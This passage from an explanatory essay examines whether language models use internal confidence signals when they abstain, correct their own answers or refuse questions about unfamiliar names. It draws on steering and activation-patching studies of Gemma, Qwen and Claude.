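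However, a mistaken estimate would leave the same kind of remainder. If a man overrates his knowledge of football, his extra confidence makes him volunteer for football questions without making him right more often. If we remove the part of his confidence that tracks his accuracy, the rest will predict when he answers but not whether he is right, even though it was part of his estimate of his chances. So the results are compatible with either a readiness to commit or a biased estimate of correctness that the model uses.

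Researchers could tell these apart by changing the stakes. If a wrong answer carried a larger penalty, a model should be less ready to commit to an answer, but its estimate of how likely it is to be right should stay the same. The formula for the rats' waiting time similarly has separate terms for the probability of being correct and for what the rat loses by waiting.

Whichever reading is right, the decisions showed a weak form of the tracking that decision confidence requires. With the standard prompt, every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones on every set of questions, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

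The follow-up also reduces the worry about how the researchers built the steering direction. Kumaran steered Gemma 4, a newer model, along a direction specific to verbal confidence, taken from activations computed before the model was asked to commit or abstain. This changed the model's later decisions. A bias against option 5 can't explain the change, but a general tendency to stand by an answer still could.

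### Catching and correcting mistakes

Better evidence of a link with correctness comes from models that check their own answers. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 trivia questions and rate each answer. They then showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked the model to answer again.

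Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. More than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong. Among the wrong answers, Gemma's earlier ratings predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.74), but its output probabilities did not (0.48). This supports the second-order account, on which the model evaluates an answer separately from producing it.

Gemma also acted on its verdicts. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It always chose the most probable token, so the improvement can't have come from random sampling. But only about a third of the wrong answers it changed became right, and neither its ratings nor the strength of its verdicts predicted which ones. A probe on its activations predicted this slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61.

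The researchers used activation patching again to test for a causal link. Hiding the content of the answers left Gemma almost unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Repairing only the line break after the answer, where Kumaran and colleagues had found a stored estimate of confidence, recovered about 74% of the lost ability at the best layer. Disrupting the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. The line break can supply the signal, but Gemma doesn't depend on it.

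Unlike the steering experiment, this experiment connects the signal to accurate judgements about the model's own answers. But the researchers altered activations only to change Gemma's verdict, so the effect on its decision to revise an answer remains untested. The results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B.

All these studies come from overlapping teams led by the same researcher at Google DeepMind, so their similar results are less convincing than a single replication by another group would be.

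### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues studied hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. Some of these features indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film.

By steering the features, the researchers could also make the model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it didn't know when it would otherwise have refused. They had found the features in a version of the model without post-training, but the same features influenced refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training taught the model to use a signal it already had.

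Researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They reported that the model declines to answer by default and that features for familiar names suppress this default. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. Activating the features for known answers made the model answer that Batkin plays chess.

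This is good evidence that a state inside a model can control whether it answers. But recognising a name isn't the same as estimating how likely an answer is to be right. Most people recognise Michael Jordan's name but couldn't say what he scored in his first professional game. A model that relied only on familiarity would be most likely to make things up about famous people's obscure achievements. The model can also detect familiarity from the question alone, before it has any answer to evaluate, so familiarity is closer to a person's sense that they *ought* to know something than to decision confidence.

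### Who sets the threshold?

The caption keyboard also abstained, in a sense, when it hid its weak suggestions. If we steered its network to give the top word a higher probability, more suggestions would appear. The keyboard as a whole therefore passes a simple test of whether it uses the signal, so we need to look at where the decision happens.

| | Caption keyboard | Chatbot that may abstain | Chatbot with an instructed threshold |
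|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The researchers, as an exact number | Nobody chooses a number; it depends on training and the prompt | The person who writes the prompt |
| What turns confidence into a decision? | A rule outside the network | The network | The network, only roughly as instructed |
| What is the confidence about? | Whether the user will type the suggested word | Whether the answer is right, or whether to commit to it | The same |

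The keyboard has a limited form of decision confidence, but its network would produce the same probabilities without the hand-written rule. In the abstention study, the network's own output was the decision, and the calculation that produced "5" could also have produced "2".

This difference can disappear in a commercial chatbot. A company could write a program that replaces an answer with "I'm not sure" whenever the output probability is too low. The product would then use confidence in the same way as the keyboard, and you couldn't tell from its caution whether the model itself uses confidence. Before crediting the model, you would need to know whether the "I'm not sure" came from the network or from software around it.

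An engineer can also delete the keyboard's rule without changing its probabilities. Nobody has yet done the equivalent with Gemma, and it might not be possible. Kumaran and colleagues describe confidence and the decision rule as two stages, but make no claim about how a network implements them. The stages might be separate mechanisms, or one mechanism that we can describe in two steps.
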